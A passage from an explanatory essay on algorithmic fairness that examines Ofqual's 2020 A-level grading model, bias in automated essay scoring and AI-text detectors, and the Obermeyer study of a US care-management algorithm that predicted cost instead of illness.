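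Some of the rise came from teachers' optimism. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. But grades would have risen somewhat even if teachers had judged every student's chances accurately, because Ofqual had asked for each student's most likely grade. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. An A is the most likely grade for each of them, but in a normal year about 200 would miss it.

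Ofqual also had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so using their grades would have favoured students at generous schools over students at strict ones. It decided to trust teachers' rankings of their students more than their grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimated grades had been right, a third too high and a sixth too low, but the estimates correlated well with the results (0.76 to 0.85). Ofqual took this to mean that teachers can rank their own classes accurately. But a high correlation between estimated and actual grades doesn't show that a teacher can put two nearly equal students in the right order.

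### How the model set the grades

Ofqual tested 11 approaches on data from 2019 and chose one called direct centre-level performance, a "centre" being a school or college. The calculation dealt with each subject at each school separately:

1. Take the school's A-level grades in the subject over the past three years, and find the share of students, $c_k$, who got grade $k$ or better.
2. Sort students nationally into ten bands by their average result at GCSE, the exams that students take at 16, and find how often students in each band got each A-level grade in the subject. Use these rates to predict the share at grade $k$ or better for the school's past students, $p_k$, and for this year's class, $q_k$.
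3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference: $$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$ Here $r$ is the share of students with usable GCSE records, in the past classes or in this one, whichever is lower.
4. Go down the teachers' rank order and hand out grades so that the class matches $P_k$ as closely as possible.
5. Turn each student's position into a mark on an artificial scale, pool the marks nationally, and move the grade boundaries until the national results match a national prediction. Students closest to a boundary change grade first.

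In a class of ordinary size, the teacher's proposed grade affected the result only through the rank order. A student's own GCSE results mattered only as part of the class average. Ofqual also chose not to give improving schools credit for their progress, because few schools improve steadily. At GCSE, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in both 2015 and 2016. This is a sound reason not to forecast a trend for every school, but it meant that students at the few improving schools got no credit for that progress.

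### A strong student in a class of 20

Suppose Maya's school has entered 60 students for A-level chemistry in the past three years, and none got above a B. All 60 were in the sixth GCSE band from the top. In this year's class of 20, Maya is in the top band and the other 19 are in the sixth. Everyone has a GCSE record, so $r=1$. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*. The school and its results are invented, but the rates for each band come from an illustration in the interim report, in which 36.1% of the top band get an A* and 78.6% get at least an A.

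| Grade or better | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's past results, $c$ | 0% | 0% | 15% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Prediction for past students, $p$ | 0.2% | 3.8% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 78.5% | 95.8% |
| Prediction for this class, $q$ | 2.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 48.5% | 79.6% | 96.0% |
| Adjusted result, $P$ | 1.8% | 3.7% | 18.9% | 52.7% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Number of students out of 20 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 19.0 |
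| Whole students | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 19 |

The model allocates the class 0.4 of an A*, which rounds down to zero, so Maya gets an A. The student ranked last gets a U, whatever grade the teachers proposed, because 5% of the school's past students failed.

Suppose instead that Maya's 19 classmates are all in the seventh band. The class has then earned only 0.35 of a grade at A or above. Although nothing about Maya has changed, she gets a B unless the national adjustment in step 5 lifts her grade. She would also get a B in the original class if she had come from abroad and had no GCSEs, because the calculation would then include no evidence that this class was stronger than earlier ones.

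### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A handful of past results cannot predict a handful of new ones, so Ofqual made an exception for small entries. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entries together:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}}+\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $H$ was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the exam boards used the model's grades. In between, they combined the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of $(15-H)/10$. For a class that has stayed the same size and has three years of history, $H$ is 1.5 times the class size. Such a class kept its teachers' grades if it had three students or fewer, so Maya would have kept her A* in a class of three. If it had ten or more, its grades came entirely from the model.

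The exception was statistically reasonable, but it meant only students in small classes benefited from their teachers' optimism. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of A*s was 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In maths, only 9% of schools had entries that small, and the share of A*s was 0.2 points above the prediction. Small classes are more common in private schools, and Taylor acknowledged to the Education Committee that the exception gave those schools an advantage.

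Ofqual had foreseen that using teachers' grades for small classes would produce extra high grades. It could have held the national totals steady by marking larger classes down, but it refused because those students would then have been worse off than in a normal year. Students in larger classes still had to compete for university places with students who kept their teachers' grades.

### What the model did to the results

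Exam boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised just over 2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. The final share of A*s was 8.9% and the share at A or above was 27.6%, both somewhat higher than in 2019. The cuts varied a good deal by subject. In a study for Ofqual, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) report that 51% of biology grades were below the teachers' grade, but only 23% in product design, where most classes were small.

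Failures caused particular anger. The model gave a U (fail) to 1.8% of entries, down from 2.5% in 2019. Teachers had expected only 0.3% to fail, so the model produced roughly 11,000 more fails than they had expected, among students who had not been able to sit the exam.

Ofqual's evidence that the grades were accurate came from running the model on 2019, when the real results were known:

| A-level subject | Students given exactly the right grade |
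|---|---|
| History | 68% |
| Biology | 65% |
| Maths | 61% |
| Physics | 59% |
| Drama | 52% |
| French | 50% |

When schools with fewer than ten entries were excluded, the model's predictions were within one grade of the actual result for over 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual compared these figures with the reliability of ordinary marking, where a second senior examiner would also quite often give a different grade. The comparison is fair up to a point, because exam results depend partly on luck, which no forecast can predict.

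The comparison with marking error still makes the model look better than it was, because the test assumed that the rank order was correct, and nobody could check whether teachers' rankings in 2020 were. Marking errors can affect any student, and an examiner can re-mark the script, whereas the model's errors fell most heavily on students who were unlike earlier students at their school, and there was no script to re-mark. Even an error of one grade could cost a student a university place.

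### The charge of class bias

Many critics said that the model favoured the privileged. The main evidence was the change in the share of grades at A or above:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 (model) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local authority control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective secondary | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
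| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The share of top grades rose by the most percentage points in private schools, which already had the highest share. The proportional rise was about a tenth in both private schools and comprehensives. The colleges did worst on both measures. They teach large classes, so they benefited little from the small-entry exception. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, pointed out that colleges are more likely to educate students from poorer backgrounds.

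Department for Education figures, a second piece of evidence, showed that at grade C and above the model had cut teachers' grades by 10.42 points for students from the lowest socio-economic group and by 8.34 points for those from the highest. This difference looks like bias if teachers were equally accurate about both groups. Ofqual read earlier research as suggesting that they probably weren't, and that teachers generally overestimate disadvantaged students more, though less among high attainers. The larger cut may therefore have removed a larger overestimate, but nobody can tell how much of it did without exam results.

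Ofqual preferred to compare the final grades with those of earlier years. Among students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods, the share of grades at A or above rose from 20.0% in 2019 to 21.0%. In the richest third it rose from 27.6% to 28.3%, so the gap narrowed slightly. Among poorer students with strong GCSEs, the share rose from 44.8% to 48.6%, a similar gain to that of richer students with strong GCSEs. The gap between students eligible for free school meals and other students widened by a percentage point, to 7.1 points, but it had been 6.8 points in 2018. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

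The figures are evidence against the claim that the model marked poorer students down as a group compared with earlier years, but they are much weaker evidence that it was fair. The model started from each school's past results, so it was almost certain to reproduce past gaps between groups. Ofqual said it aimed neither to widen nor to narrow those gaps. The comparison mainly tested whether teachers had ranked some groups unfairly low within their classes.

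In the 2021 study, Noden and colleagues looked for students whose grades from the model totalled at least three grades below their teachers' grades, which happened to 10.3% of students. After allowing for school and subject, they found no evidence that poverty, special educational needs or home language made this more likely. Female and Asian students had slightly higher odds. At a typical school, the estimated chance was 15.7% for a white female student and 14.5% for a white male student.

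Controlling for the school is suitable for testing whether students in the same school fared differently, but it removes differences between schools. The complaint was largely that students fared differently because of the school they attended. Background data were also missing for more than 40% of students at private schools and at sixth-form colleges, where the dispute was sharpest.

### Correct totals and wrong grades

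Even a perfect result on every group comparison would not have helped Maya. To match a normal year, the model has to give 800 of Taylor's 1,000 students an A and 200 a B. If the rank order contains no information about who would have underperformed in the exam, 160 of the 200 students given a B would have got an A, and 160 of the 800 given an A would have got a B. The model would then get 320 students' grades wrong even though the total number of each grade is exactly right.

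Giving all 1,000 students an A would be wrong for only 200 of them, and every error would be in the student's favour. Ministers wanted grade totals to stay stable, while Ofqual's first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. These aims conflict, and a better formula could have reduced the conflict only by predicting individual students' grades more accurately.

Checks on group averages miss errors of this kind because, within a group such as girls or poor students, a grade that is too low at one school cancels out a grade that is too high at another. Taylor told the Education Committee that there were "two different ideas of fairness" and that the model had served one of them, since it made grades depend less on how generous a school's teachers were and more on how well its earlier students had done.

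The Wisconsin Supreme Court had considered a similar objection in *Loomis* and accepted scores based on other people's behaviour, provided that a judge could depart from them. English students had no such safeguard on results day, which also raised the question of whether their right not to be subject to automated decisions had been breached. In an ordinary year, a student from a school with no previous top grades can still earn one in the exam, but the model removed that chance without replacing it.

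Ofqual knew that strong students at weak schools were at risk. It estimated that about 0.2% of results were anomalous, which would be some 1,400 A-level grades. That estimate covers only grades odd enough to notice, and the 2019 test suggests that far more were wrong, at least a third of the total in most subjects. Ofqual considered extra rules to correct the anomalies before results day, but its lawyers advised that these would involve arbitrary judgements, so it planned to rely on appeals. Students could complain directly only about bias or discrimination, and their school had to appeal for them on any other grounds.

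The other safeguard was an autumn exam series. When ministers cancelled the summer exams, Ofqual hoped that universities would hold places open until January for students who then did better. But schools stayed closed longer than expected, and no arrangements for late entry were made. Taylor admitted that by July the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative.

### Scotland, the International Baccalaureate and the withdrawal

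Two other exam systems ran into trouble before England's. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma taught in schools worldwide, issued results in July based on coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's record, then raised some grades in August after protests. Scotland published its results on 4 August. Its exam authority had kept closer to teachers' estimates than Ofqual did, but still cut the estimated pass rate in Highers, the main exams for university entry, by 15.2 percentage points in the most deprived areas and 6.9 in the least deprived. As in England, the larger cut in deprived areas could reflect either bias or more generous estimates there. The Scottish government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August. Taylor took this as evidence that England's model would still have failed if it had given teachers' estimates more weight.

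Williamson responded to Scotland's retreat by promising that English students could appeal on the strength of their mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. Ofqual doubted this could work, because schools had run their mocks in very different ways. Results came out on Thursday 13 August. At about three o'clock on Saturday, Ofqual published its conditions for mock appeals, which Taylor said it had agreed with Williamson's office. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at around ten and took the conditions down. It now expected mock appeals to give 85% or 90% of students their teachers' grades anyway, and to leave out a minority who had no suitable mock. On Sunday evening it decided to abandon the model, and announced this on Monday 17 August, three days before GCSE results were due.

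Students received the higher of the model's grade and their teachers' grade. Noden and colleagues report that 68% of A-level students had at least one grade raised. Because nobody's grade went down, the share at A or above had to be at least 37.7%, which was at least 12 points higher than the year before. Ministers had told Ofqual to prevent this rise.

Nobody accepted full blame. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". When an MP asked at what point it had mutated, Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's head of research, said she didn't believe it ever had. She was right, since the published method would produce those results. Taylor apologised and accepted Ofqual's share of responsibility, but he denied that a better algorithm would have helped. He thought the fundamental mistake was believing the public would ever accept grades of this kind. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally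 Collier, resigned later that month, while Williamson stayed in office.

Ministers cancelled the exams and set the target for the results. Ofqual officials had warned them repeatedly, including in a 7 August briefing to the prime minister's office about exceptional students and small classes. But Taylor also told MPs that Ofqual could decline a direction that contradicted its legal duties, which included maintaining public confidence. If it was clear from the start that a forecast would be too inaccurate for individuals to accept, Ofqual had grounds to refuse the direction.

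Withholding details of the model also made outside criticism harder. The committee had asked for the full model in July, but Ofqual held back the algebra and the definition of a small entry until results day, on the grounds that schools could otherwise have worked out their students' grades early. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help but, according to Halfon, found Ofqual's conditions too strict to accept. Publishing the method with an invented class like Maya's would have revealed no one's grade and would have shown the problem in time to deal with it.

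Universities had been filling places since the Thursday, so a student whose grade improved on the Monday might find that the place had already gone. Students from other years had to compete with the much higher grades of 2020. Withdrawing the model also restored the differences between generous and strict grading at different schools, which the model was meant to remove. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was receiving more complaints about the reversal than about the original results.

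He had also heard from a teacher whose school had allowed only one A* in a subject because only one student had achieved it the year before. Ofqual replied that its guidance had never required this, though it had suggested that schools check their grades against past results. The return to teachers' grades did not help a student who had lost an A* this way, and the student had no right to appeal on the ground that the teachers had got the grade wrong.

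## Software that marks essays and detects AI-written text

Essay-scoring software, which researchers have been developing since the 1960s, analyzes what a student has written, whereas Ofqual's 2020 model graded students without analyzing any of their work. Since 2023, many schools and universities have also used detectors, which estimate whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text.

### Scores from measured features

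In 1966 Ellis Page scored 276 high-school essays with a system that used 32 measured features of each text. Its scores correlated with human marks at 0.65, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020).

The best-documented later system is e-rater. It belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The software counts errors in grammar, usage and spelling, and measures vocabulary, word length and structure. The score is a weighted sum of these features. ETS fits the weights to human marks on thousands of essays.

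*Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), an ETS paper, acknowledges that automated scoring systems cannot directly assess argument, critical thinking or factual accuracy. This made early versions easy to fool. When ETS invited writing experts to trick e-rater, the software gave the top score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human markers gave it the lowest. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic text.

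### What ETS found when it compared groups

A 1999 study had already found that e-rater gave Chinese speakers higher marks than human readers did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. Later studies, summarised in a collection that includes ETS's *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, measured the gaps on the GRE. These are average marks out of 6 from 2009 and 2010, for essays that discuss a general issue:

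| Test takers | Human | e-rater | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

ETS treated a group difference above 0.10 standard deviations as a warning sign, and only the result for China exceeds that threshold here. On the GRE's other task, in which test takers criticise an argument, e-rater also marked African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than humans did.

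Language alone does not explain the result for China, since test takers in Taiwan mostly speak the same language but did not show the same gap. The ETS researchers suspected that the cause was coaching schools in mainland China, which encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, correct English. When experts re-marked the essays with the largest discrepancies, they concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length.

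A weighted sum lets an essay's strengths make up for its faults in a way that human markers may not accept. Suppose an average essay gets 3.5, and a long essay with advanced vocabulary gains one point for those features and loses half a point for frequent grammar errors. The sum gives it a 4, but a human marker whose rule is that an essay with frequent errors can get at most a 3 will give it a 3. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human markers seemed to follow such rules.

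ETS responded by using e-rater on the GRE only to check human marks. If the two scores were within half a point, the human mark stood. Otherwise a second person marked the essay, and the final mark was the average of the two human marks. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader, so these extra readings used up a good part of the possible savings.

The check prevented e-rater's errors from entering GRE marks directly, but it could not catch a bias the software shared with the first human marker, because their scores would agree. TOEFL had less protection, although all its intended users are non-native speakers. Zhang reports that its final essay marks combined e-rater's score with human ratings.

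### Why human marks cannot settle the question

In the GRE figures, human markers gave white test takers an average of 0.47 points more than African American test takers, while e-rater gave them 0.51 points more. Comparing the software with the human markers tests only the extra 0.04 points. It cannot show how much of the 0.47-point gap came from differences in schooling, the choice of task or bias among the markers.

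Zhang lists stereotyping among the known errors of human markers and warns that software trained on their marks can inherit it. Even markers who don't know a student's name may react to a dialect or a typical second-language error. The hiring tool trained on ratings that marked women down had the same problem.

Suppose two groups write equally good essays, all worth a 4, but human markers give group B an average of 3.5. Software that copies the markers exactly will pass any test of agreement with them, while software that gives every essay a 4 will appear biased in favour of group B by half a point. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes that AI scores should be equally accurate for every group and should match human marks on average in each group. Under these criteria, the software that copies the biased marks would count as fair and the software that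 marks the essays correctly would not.

Outside evidence can help show whether the software or the human markers are right. Expert re-marking of Chinese essays, for example, gave a reason to think that e-rater was wrong and the original markers were right. ETS also compared GRE essay marks with grades for samples of test takers' coursework. The correlation was slightly higher for a single human marker (0.31) than for e-rater (0.24), but both figures are low, and people had graded the coursework too. Researchers can also keep the essay the same and change only what the marker is told about the student. Any difference in marks must then come from that information or from chance, so the researchers do not need to know the correct mark.

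### How a language model marks an essay

A large language model can mark an essay without a list of features. The user sends it the essay, the question and a scoring guide, and asks for a mark. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), for instance, the instructions describe the model as an expert grader for students in grades 6 to 12 and ask for a score from 1 to 6. Some researchers add a few marked essays as examples. Others fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights on essays that people have already marked. Nobody chooses which features the model should reward, so the reasons for a mark are harder to trace than with e-rater.

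Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for ETS on 13,121 essays by American school students. GPT-4o gave an average mark of 2.8 and humans gave 3.7, according to The Hechinger Report. The gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students than for others, although neither the model nor the human markers had been given the students' race. The model may have reacted to something in their writing. The wider gap may also have arisen because human markers gave Asian Americans an above-average 4.3, and a model that rarely gives high marks will lower the scores of any group with many high marks by more. Comparing essays with the same human mark would help to separate the two explanations.

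In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a scoring guide, three marked examples and 5,592 essays by American students on six topics. In separate sessions they asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language. When it gave a definite answer about language, it was right 75% to 87% of the time.

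Yang and colleagues' clearest results on marking concern first language. GPT-4o's marks differed more between native and non-native writers when it had correctly identified their background, and on some topics its errors for non-native writers were larger in those cases. The essays easiest to recognise as non-native probably had the most unusual grammar, and GPT-4o may simply weigh grammar differently from human markers, so these results do not show that it marked students according to a guess about their background. The sample is also small, since five of the six topics had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each. An earlier test of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

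Gayed (2026) ran a much larger study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The model's marks fell in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official ones for 78% of essays. Within every band, it gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian ones.

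Some of that difference may be justified, because the bands are wide. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data do not show where in a band an essay fell. Official markers put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. German speakers' medium essays were therefore probably closer to the top of the band, so a perfectly accurate marker would also have scored them higher.

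The direction of the gap seems to depend on the system. E-rater gave test takers in China higher scores than human markers did, while GPT-4o gave Asian Americans lower scores than human markers did. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on student selection in which the size and direction of bias changed between versions. The findings on GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are therefore weak evidence about the newer models that teachers use now.

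*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. The marks changed with the stated race, social class and type of school. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than a gap between group averages, and it does not depend on human marks. However, the test used an old model, and schools can avoid this particular problem by leaving out personal details.

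Dialect is not easy to remove from an essay. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that language models favour standard academic English, but notes that little is known about how such biases affect automated feedback on writing.

Older complaints about machine marking do not all apply to language models. In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to assess undergraduate economics answers and found no consistent preference for long answers, one of e-rater's faults. GPT-4's rankings agreed with those of human examiners about as well as the examiners' rankings agreed with each other. The researchers did not compare groups of students. In 2013 Zhang thought automated scoring was too immature to be the only marker in high-stakes tests. EU law now classes systems that assess students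 as high-risk.

### How detectors of AI-written text work

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model estimates the probability $p_i$ of each word, given the words before it. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big).$$

If every word in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity, and a detector can flag any text that scores below a threshold. But people who write with a limited vocabulary also choose likely words, so the detector can flag their writing too.

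In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays that Chinese students had written without AI. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025).

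The two sets of essays differed in other ways besides the writers' first language, such as the writers' age and the essay topics. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so students could have avoided suspicion by using ChatGPT. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

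### The makers' replies and later tests

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a reply from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Turnitin said its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The company thus concedes the bias for short texts, and its claim about longer ones relies on its own tests.

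At launch Turnitin claimed to detect 97% of AI-written text with a false positive rate of 1%. It later admitted that the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. OpenAI withdrew its own detector within six months, after finding that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which chatbots wrote 1,000:

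| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, launch figures | 970 | 90 | 8% |
| Turnitin, four times the false positives | 970 | 360 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 260 | 810 | 76% |

Even a 1% false-positive rate can affect many students over time. If the errors were independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably are not independent, because the same writing style can trigger the same error repeatedly. The average student's risk of being falsely flagged at least once would then be lower, but a few students would face a series of accusations.

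Not all later tests reproduce the bias. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) examined essays in Czech and found that non-native writers' text was on average less predictable (higher in perplexity) than native writers', the opposite of the English result. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a test by Wang and colleagues on letters written for publication. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human-written, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished the language.

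This result is encouraging for people who write without help, although Du and Koga object that the test treated authors at American institutions as native speakers. It creates a different problem for students whose university lets them correct their English with AI, because a flag doesn't show whether they used AI to polish an essay or to write it. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that a text's subject and its writer's habits may also explain high scores for non-native writing, and compares original and edited versions of the same text to separate these effects.

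### Accusations and appeals

A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but an AI detector usually provides only a label and a percentage. An accused student has no source to examine, whereas Eric Loomis could check the 21 answers behind his COMPAS report. The student also cannot easily prove that nobody else wrote the essay. Drafts and a document's edit history are better evidence, if the student has kept them.

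Relying on teachers' suspicions instead of detectors might not be fairer. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for bias in detectors, cites research in which human judges were more likely to suspect Asian and Hispanic writers of using AI when the writers were described as domestic students.

In a 2026 case, a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then appealed and won (Wallace, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, 2026). One successful appeal does not show how often universities correct such mistakes, and counts of overturned decisions omit students who accept a wrong penalty without appealing.

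## The American care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known example of algorithmic bias in medicine is a commercial score that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, not to diagnose them. A high score helped the patient, unlike a high COMPAS score, so the harm fell on sick people who scored too low to be chosen. The score became the standard example because outside researchers could see its inputs, its label and what later happened to the patients, which is rare for a commercial product. They traced the bias to the label, and the company that made the score confirmed the finding on its own data.

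### The programme and its thresholds

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and more primary-care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use scores to decide who gets a place.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one such score at a large academic hospital. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Race was not an input. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

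The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary-care doctors and asked whether the patients would benefit. Neither step guaranteed a place, and enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample.

### Sicker patients with the same score

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all of them insured, using data from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, among those who had the disease, than white patients with the same score.

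Comparing selection rates by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score selected them at a higher rate than white patients (roughly 4.5% compared with 2.8%). The gap should have been wider, since Black patients averaged 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate what share of the selected patients should have been Black. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which readers could easily misread as meaning that 46.5% of Black patients would get help.

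A real score would probably not reach 46.5% either. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when calculating a score. It also added only Black patients from below the threshold, although some white patients there may have been just as sick. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black.

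### Why a good prediction of cost was a bad measure of need

The score predicted spending well for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. By the usual test, the score was close to calibrated for cost. But it understated Black patients' illness, because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

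Suppose Anne and Denise have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Anne lives near a clinic and sees a specialist for each condition. Denise works shifts, has no car and misses many appointments. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| | Anne | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Next year's cost, predicted and actual | $12,000 | $8,000 |
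| Put forward for extra care | Yes | No |
| Conditions needed to qualify | 4 | 6 |

These figures are invented, and the gap is larger than the gap at the hospital. The model predicts both bills perfectly, so making it more accurate would not help Denise. Nor would removing race from the inputs, because her lower bills reflect her poorer access to care. If patients like Denise are more often Black, Black patients will on average be sicker than white patients with the same score.

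At this hospital, Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The average Black patient still cost more than the average white patient ($8,442 against $7,540), because Black patients were sicker on average. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for these differences, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

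Cost had some practical advantages as a label. Insurance claims record it precisely, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The hospital also had a reason to predict future bills, because its patients were in contracts that made it share the financial risk of their care. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Such an evaluation cannot show whether cost is a bad measure of illness, because it uses cost as the standard of accuracy. Tests of COMPAS against arrest records have the same weakness.

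### Three labels compared

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, using the same method each time and changing only the label. They tested the models on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
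|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. But a care-management programme cannot save most of that money. It saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and the two models' groups accounted for almost the same share of these avoidable costs (18.2% for the new model and 18.7% for the old). Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have done better to predict avoidable cost than total cost, and it would have selected more Black patients as a result.

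Predicting avoidable cost does not remove all of the bias, because patients who struggle to reach a hospital will also have lower emergency bills. The choice between the two alternative labels depends on whether the programme is mainly meant to prevent crises or to help the sickest patients.

### Repairing the score with its developer

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores.

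The two sides then built a new version together, with the researchers working unpaid. They kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The researchers and the company cooperated more than ProPublica and Northpointe had, partly because the repair needed no new statistical technique and did not require the company to give up predicting cost entirely. The researchers had also signed no confidentiality agreement, so they could publish whatever they found.

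The 84% figure comes from an experiment, though, not a product in use. It measures the gap in chronic conditions, which is close to what the new label was designed to predict, so a large improvement is unsurprising. It does not show that 84% of the patients who missed out would now get care, or that their health would improve.

### The company's defence and the official enquiries

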